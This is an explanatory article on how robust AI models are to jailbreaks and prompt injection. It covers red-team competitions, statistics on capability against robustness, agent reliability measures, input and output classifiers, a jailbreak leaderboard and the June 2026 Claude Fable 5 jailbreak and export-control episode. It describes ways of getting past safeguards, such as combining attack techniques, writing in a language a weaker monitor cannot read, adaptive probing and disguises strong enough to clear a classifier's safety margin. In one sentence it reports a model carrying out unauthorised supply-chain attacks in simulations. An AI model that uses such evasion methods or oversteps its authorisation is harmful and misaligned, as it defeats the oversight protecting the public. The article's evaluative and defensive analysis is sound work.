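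The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The models therefore lay roughly along a single scale of robustness, unlike Go programs, among which cycles occur. GPQA scores were poor predictors of a model's place on that scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often (8.5% against 4.8%). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, makes the same point in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

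Newer models seem harder to attack. Zou credits some recent ones with "incredible progress" in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. In the rerun, attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison favors the newer model, because it had not been in the competition and nobody had designed any of the attacks for it. Gray Swan has repeated the event several times since, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

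### What an R² of 0.097 means

Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at AISI, gave a talk on jailbreaks that included a plot of GPQA scores against robustness, with data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the fit as R² = 0.097. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variation left around the line) / (total variation)

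GPQA scores explain 9.7% of the variance in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. Predicting a model's robustness from its GPQA score reduces the typical error by about 5% compared with always guessing the average. If both scores were normally distributed, then in a randomly chosen pair of models, the one with the higher GPQA score would be more robust about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

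Dziemian and colleagues report almost the same figure, a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA and attack success. Davies doesn't say which competition supplied the plot, so the two results may come from the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The −0.31 correlation has a p-value of 0.3. If GPQA and attack success were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. With the sign reversed to measure robustness instead of attack success, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.74. The data are therefore compatible both with no relationship and with one in which capability accounts for half the variation in robustness.

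Even a perfect correlation between GPQA scores and robustness would not show whether any of the models is safe enough. The two rankings could match exactly while the best model still failed in a third of the scenarios.

Davies attributes recent improvements mainly to companies putting more effort into safeguards, and much less to smarter models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The trend with GPQA is far too slight to explain a jump that large.

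### Reliability without an attacker

A model can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer agents behave more dependably as well as scoring higher. Their starting point is that an average success rate hides how failures are distributed, and two other measures bring this out. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, then over k independent runs

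pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks. The table compares two imaginary agents that both have a 60% average.

| Agent | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60 tasks out of 100, never the other 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

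The second agent is better for a programmer who can run it five times and keep whichever answer passes the tests. The first is better for an airline that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised, because staff can learn which requests not to give it. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task succeeds in all five runs only 59% of the time.

Repeated attempts help an attacker in the same way that they help a model under pass@k. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because some targets are easy to compromise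 while others resist most attacks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. For τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, they used the 26 of 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

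The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Outcome consistency on a task that an agent solves with probability p is (2p − 1)², so the two agents in the table score 1 and 0.04.

Predictability is measured with a Brier score, which compares the agent's stated confidence with the outcome and partly rewards accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.95, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.76, though both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier scores and accuracy across chat models, and warned against using the measure to compare models. Some of the small rise in overall reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy.

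Robustness here means accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail on a fifth of calls, changed the format of data, and reworded instructions with the typos and abbreviations that people use. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models.

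Calibration, robustness and compliance with rules generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. (Companies rarely publish model sizes, so the comparison is between product tiers.) Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also favor smaller models, because an agent that fails a task every time gets the maximum consistency score, and weak models have more tasks they always fail.

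None of this measures worst-case robustness. The study excludes adversarial attacks, and only one of its checks, which tests whether a customer can talk the agent out of company policy, resembles one. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to sound natural, not to cause failures, and the score averages over five of them. The researchers leave safety violations out of the overall score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

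### Confounding by safeguard investment

Suppose capability has no effect on robustness, but companies with large budgets spend heavily on both. One such company's models score 80% and 85% on GPQA, and attacks on each succeed 1% of the time. A company with a smaller budget has models that score 60% and 65%, and attacks on each succeed 6% of the time. Within each company, the more capable model is no more robust, but across all four models capability and robustness are strongly correlated. A buyer could use this correlation to guess which model is more robust, but it would not mean that a developer could make a model more robust by making it more capable.

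Confounding can also hide a real effect. In the 2026 competition, attack success within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from another developer, was also very capable but had the highest attack success rate, which weakens the correlation across the group. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. But three models are weak evidence for an effect within families, and Anthropic may have given its larger models more safety training.

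The usual way to control for differences between developers is to compare only models from the same developer. That would leave very little data, because only three of the nine developers had more than one of the 13 models in the competition. Adjusting directly for spending on safeguards is not possible either, because companies do not publish it.

Testing a single model with and without its safeguards keeps differences in capability from confounding the comparison. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the model alone and 2.09% with added safeguards. The safeguards cut successful attacks by 70% without changing the model's benchmark scores. Differences between companies can be larger still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research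 group FAR.AI, reports that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. Switching off vendors' filters, as the competition did, removes one source of confounding but leaves differences in safety training.

### Narrow ranges and saturated tests

Competitions mostly include leading models, whose capability scores lie close together, and a narrow range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is strong. Let r be the correlation across all models, and u the spread of capability scores in the sample as a fraction of the spread across all models. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the sample is

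r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

If the correlation across the full range of models is 0.6, and a narrower group has 0.4 times the spread in capability, the correlation within that group is 0.29, close to the figure from the competition. R² falls from 0.36 to 0.08, though a given gain in capability still brings the same gain in robustness. But range restriction can't explain the slightly negative correlations for jailbreaks in *Safetywashing*, because those models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger.

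Measurement error also weakens correlations. If only 70% of the variation in each score reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.42. Robustness scores contain substantial error. In a prompt injection test reported in *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while simpler automatic checks classified 15.4% as compromised. In the competitions, participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

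A benchmark stops distinguishing the leading models once they all score near the top. On a test with 200 questions, two models that would each get 90% right in the long run will often differ by two or three points by chance. If the leading models' scores fall within that margin, their order is mostly noise and predicts little. A harder benchmark would help distinguish them.

Robustness scores can saturate when every model fails. In the 2025 competition, every model failed in every scenario, so the share of scenarios broken was identical across models and cannot be related to their GPQA scores. When Zou and colleagues reran successful attacks, a single attack per scenario separated the models well, breaking between 20% and 60% of scenarios depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario brought most models close to 100%. Robustness could therefore correlate with capability when attackers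 get one attempt per scenario but show almost no correlation when they get ten, and an attacker willing to try ten times would find little difference between the models.

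## Red-team tests of deployed systems

An attacker who uses a commercial chatbot has to get past all of its safeguards at once, including the kind of extra filter that vendors switched off for the 2026 prompt injection competition. Testers have broken into most of the complete systems they have attacked. The work has taken anywhere from ten minutes to thousands of hours. Two recent systems resisted every attack in one large test.

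### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compares tests of two models released six months apart, in which an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first model took ten minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same.

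Even so, seven hours is less than a working day for one specialist. The comparison also covers only two models and the field that companies defend most heavily. There has been much less progress on other models and topics.

Some very recent systems were vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others resisted specialists for many hours. AISI often found models much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology, partly because some companies run extra monitoring models that check only for biological misuse. Topics with few innocent uses are also easier to block without hindering legitimate users. Safeguards were uneven even within a single topic, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

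Testers quickly broke open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. Developers can try to remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but AISI considers it unclear how well this works in practice. Testers broke closed systems from less careful companies about as quickly as open ones.

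AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying defences, and to which products they give the best ones. The timing supports this view, since the gains in biology followed faster repair of universal jailbreaks and new layers of protection, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. General capability contributed little to these gains, which is consistent with the weak correlation between GPQA scores and robustness. But the report names no models and gives no spending figures, so outsiders can't check how closely robustness follows investment.

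AISI also gives a practical example of the weakness that Ball and colleagues proved for filters. An attacker talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so weakly defended models will eventually have any dangerous abilities of today's best-defended models. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this, giving governments and others time to prepare.

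### Input and output classifiers

Anthropic's layer is the best documented of the new ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of filters trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many examples of allowed and blocked prompts and answers, and further steps translate these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains one classifier to read the user's prompt and a second to read the chatbot's answer as it appears and, if necessary, stop it partway through.

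In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against the same model with classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online and invited the public to attack it. After about five days and an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

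Those thousands of hours are not comparable with AISI's seven hours, because they are the total for all participants, including many who made little progress, while AISI timed an expert who succeeded. An attacker could be either kind of person, so a company would need both figures to judge its risk.

Checking prompts and answers separately can also miss harmful exchanges, because an answer may look harmless without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore uses a classifier that checks the whole exchange. Running it on everything would take a lot of compute, so a lighter first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system includes linear probes, which are very simple classifiers applied to the chatbot's internal activity instead of its words. Probes need almost no extra compute because the chatbot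 has already produced that activity.

This design needed 40 times less computation than running the full exchange classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The company improved robustness while reducing both computation and refusals, without relying on a more capable chatbot.

On a service with ten million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day, nearly all of them to people with no bad intent. The rate can be much higher for users in a sensitive field, and a company may decide that it is refusing too many requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and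 toxicology.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on four systems

AISI doesn't name the systems it breaks, so buyers can't use its results to choose between them. FAR.AI names the systems it tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who also worked on the attacks against KataGo, tested the main model from each of four companies through its commercial interface, with the company's safeguards in place.

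The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because companies tend to patch the exact versions that circulate. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others add to it, disguise it, or follow up on the model's first reply. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

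The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. Half were for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical but had an openly stated harmful purpose.

Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the evaluation dropped weak attacks early. It first tested each attack on eight requests per domain, and the attack had to succeed on at least four. Attacks that passed were tested on 24 new requests and again had to succeed on half. The remaining attacks were tested on all 72 requests, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

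| Model | Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | none found |

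The second column comes from a separate check in which the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted the request if any of the ten replies complied. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally safe by this measure, but the red-team test found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one and none for the other. A buyer who tested the two models only with plain harmful requests would miss this difference.

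The weaker models failed even though they could recognise harm. When Timm and colleagues asked each model to label the requests as harmful or safe, Gemini labelled or blocked all 360 as harmful, and Grok did so for 359.

The expert's attacks were much more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. The shares were 77% and 6.3% for Grok, and 46% and 1.8% for Gemini. The expert had not tuned the attacks to either model. Random and expert attacks succeeded in largely the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models and five domains. The expert was therefore mostly exploiting the same weak points more effectively, and a low-effort random search would have been enough to show a developer where they were.

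Newer versions were not always safer. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none in any domain.

### Where the blocks are

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four current models. The companies' automatic filters are a likely reason. Timm and colleagues recorded how often a company's system rejected a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. Gemini's system rejected at least 97% of biological requests but fewer than 3% in every other domain. Grok's system rejected over 80% of biological requests, 39% of chemical ones and very few of the rest. Claude Fable 5's system rejected every request in all five domains.

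The filters can't fully explain these results. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected few chemical or explosives requests at this stage, yet no universal jailbreak worked on those requests either. Its training or later checks presumably blocked the attacks. Grok's chemical filter blocked two in five plain requests but gave little protection against disguised ones.

Timm and colleagues turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no jailbreak in their collection, and none that someone could readily find by combining its parts, should reliably get usable help with these five kinds of harm. They recommend several layers of defence to meet it. A company can monitor the model's hidden reasoning and internal activity, filter prompts and answers separately, and train the model to give its developer's rules priority over a user's instructions. The company should also test combinations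 of attacks, because a defence that stops two techniques separately may fail when an attacker uses them together.

The standard uses only publicly described defences that other companies already run in their products. A company that fails therefore has little excuse, but passing proves little about its security, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

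### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, found by dividing the total spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of those found may be close copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of finding the first one:

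cost = (price per attempt) × (attempts per attack) × (attacks tried before one works) × (correction for near-copies)

The cost estimates assume an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. Excluding biology, the estimates range by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the eight-request check, they rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

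The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain on average, at $24 per jailbreak, but its first jailbreak cost $206, the most of the four domains that failed. This may be because the successful cyber attacks resembled each other more, so a high count reflected fewer separate weaknesses. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

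For a model with no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound instead. Suppose a fraction p of all possible attacks would work. The chance that n random attacks all fail is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker searching at random should expect to try at least 333 to find one that works. The leaderboard's figure of more than $14,200 is a minimum of this kind multiplied by the cost of testing each attack.

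That figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any defence. If the team had run ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been roughly ten times higher, but the models would have been no safer. The true cost could be anything above the bound, so the test can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

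The bound also holds only for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. On the two weaker models, a skilled person's attacks were 12 and 26 times as likely to work as random ones, so an expert might find a working attack on the stronger models for less than $14,200. Other attackers would pay more, because they would have to build the tools themselves and the estimate covers only the price of using the model, not labour or replacing accounts that a company closes.

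### Missed jailbreaks

Three automated graders judged each reply. One scored how fully it complied, another whether it addressed the request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. To check the graders, the team labelled 600 replies by hand and reviewed every disagreement a second time. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks.

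These misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% and count as universal. An attack that worked on 80% would score about 61%. In biology, the graders missed a third of true jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold in biology. But the misses still weaken the finding that no current model had a universal jailbreak in biology.

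Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models, since the miss rates for Gemini and Grok were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. The miss rate for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, is unknown because the 200 hand-labelled replies from these models included no true jailbreaks. The gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is too large for grading errors to explain. However, a model with a count of zero could still be vulnerable to attacks that work on most requests in a domain.

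The graders didn't check whether the answers were correct, either. Some earlier jailbreaks made models less capable, which would have protected the public a little. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve.

A more serious limit is that every attack was static. The team left out adaptive methods because running them for every request would have cost too much. The team notes that static attacks tend to stop improving against the best-defended systems, where adaptive attacks do the most damage. A zero on this leaderboard, like KataGo's good results against adversaries it had already faced, therefore doesn't show that a system would withstand new attacks.

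### Newer models and their benchmark scores

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on both kinds of test. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of skill at exploiting software flaws, far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

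OpenAI says it used new training techniques to make Astra more robust and invested more in the model's own refusals. Astra was also the more capable model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of capability and safety training on robustness.

Robustness can also depend heavily on the rest of the system. Sol's refusals held in 59% of cases on OpenAI's tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the complete product. The difference may be partly due to the different attacks used in the two tests, and probably also to the classifiers OpenAI had added for GPT-5.6, some of which check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. OpenAI says it also improved its safeguards for Astra so that they can better track an attacker across conversations.

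Resisting jailbreaks is only one part of safety, because a model can cause harm without being jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute found, for example, that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Anthropic's releases allow a cleaner comparison because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The cyber safeguards caused the loss, on tasks unrelated to hacking. Ranking the two by benchmark score would put the less protected version first.

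According to the same post, when Fable's safeguards block a request, they can pass it to an older, less capable model instead of refusing. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful break happened on that fallback model, so testing only the new model would have missed them all.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that both models beat their predecessors on most capability tests and that Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection. However, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more willing than Claude Opus 5 to believe users who claimed without proof that they had permission. Safety instructions added by Anthropic's chat product improved its handling of harmful requests.

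Google's Gemini 4 Argon did far better than earlier Gemini models in prompt injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues. The tests left out Google's external filters, so they describe the model and not the product that customers use. A model that ignores hidden instructions may still answer a well-disguised request from its user.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision. Anthropic again relies on biology and cyber safeguards to make its latest Fable model suitable for general release. The abilities those safeguards restrict are growing. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus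 5.5.

### Attackers who adapt

An outside study tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the AI Security Lab at the Italian institute AI4I, used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In these attacks, one language model tries to jailbreak another. Three other models judged every apparent success by majority vote.

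*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both Claude models resisted most attacks. Static disguises hardly worked any more, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that were repeatedly revised. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either model. The results are compatible because the 2026 study counted successes on individual requests, and an attack can work on many requests without being universal. However, they suggest that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak partly because it used static attacks.

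Adaptive methods have also produced universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that creates them against the best-defended systems by repeatedly testing prompts on the live target. This removes much of the need for expert time, which AISI had used to measure progress two months earlier. The search should be easier to notice than a single clever prompt, though, because the safeguards block many of its prompts. A company could catch it by reviewing accounts over time, but not by judging each message separately.

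None of these tests shows a deployed system withstanding skilled attackers who adapt. Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's test in July 2026, but weeks earlier the US government had restricted it over a cyber jailbreak that Anthropic then had to fix. OpenAI says that internal and external testers tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra and that it is significantly more robust than Sol. This compares it with an older model and doesn't imply that every jailbreak attempt failed. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and how serious those could be depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold for critical severity.

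## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the scoring of severity

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it worldwide three days later, although its benchmark scores had not changed. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the model's safeguards, and the US Commerce Department had then put the model under export controls. The episode led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which attack success rates do not measure.

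### Nineteen days offline

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. It was also exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave access only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, even an Anthropic employee. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic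 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing a review of "diversion risks", an export-control term for the chance that a product will reach someone who should not have it.

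### The grounds for the order

Outsiders had little information at first. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

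Later accounts all begin with a jailbreak but differ on who found it. Anthropic mentions only Amazon's researchers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions researchers at Amazon and several other companies. According to press reports collected in Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

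The two sides also disagreed about the strength of the evidence. CNAS reports that Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

A senior official also blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says it moved quickly, and its timeline does not mention a refusal.

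The jailbreak report clearly prompted the order, but it seems unlikely to have been the only reason. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, so a way past those safeguards did not obviously justify restricting Mythos. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one.

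### What the jailbreak unlocked

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that tried to write the demonstration code succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

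This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder problems the Amazon researchers did not try. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure is for a static attack that Anthropic had already seen. KataGo's patches worked about as well against the adversaries they were built for, but new adversaries then defeated them.

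Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent the letter, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### The safety margin

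Anthropic argues that the jailbreak did little harm because it got only as far as the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A simplified classifier shows how such a margin works. Suppose it gives each request a score from 0 (clearly harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful) and blocks everything at or above a threshold t. Suppose also that an attacker's disguise lowers any request's score by up to δ. The attacker can then get a request through if its original score is below

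t + δ

With t at 0.8 and δ at 0.3, the limit is 1.1, so even the most harmful request gets through. Lowering t to 0.5 reduces the limit to 0.8. The same disguise then works only for requests that would score between 0.5 and 0.8 without it. But the lower threshold also blocks undisguised requests in that range, most of which are innocent. A disguise with a δ of more than 0.5 would still get every request through, so the margin protects only against attacks up to a certain strength.

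Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. They should allow benign work, such as debugging, but sometimes block it by mistake.

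The Amazon finding is hard to place in one group. Finding flaws that weaker models can also find is low-risk on this list, but developing exploits is high-risk, and one of the outputs was a working demonstration. Anthropic's description of the whole episode as routine defensive work therefore depends more on other models being able to do the same than on the kind of task.

The margin also restricts legitimate users. Professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, lose access to the model for much of their ordinary work. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Tech Jack Solutions reports an early figure from Anthropic that the classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate, and some users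 are affected far more than others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the biology filters were strict enough for the question "What is protein?" to trigger a downgrade.

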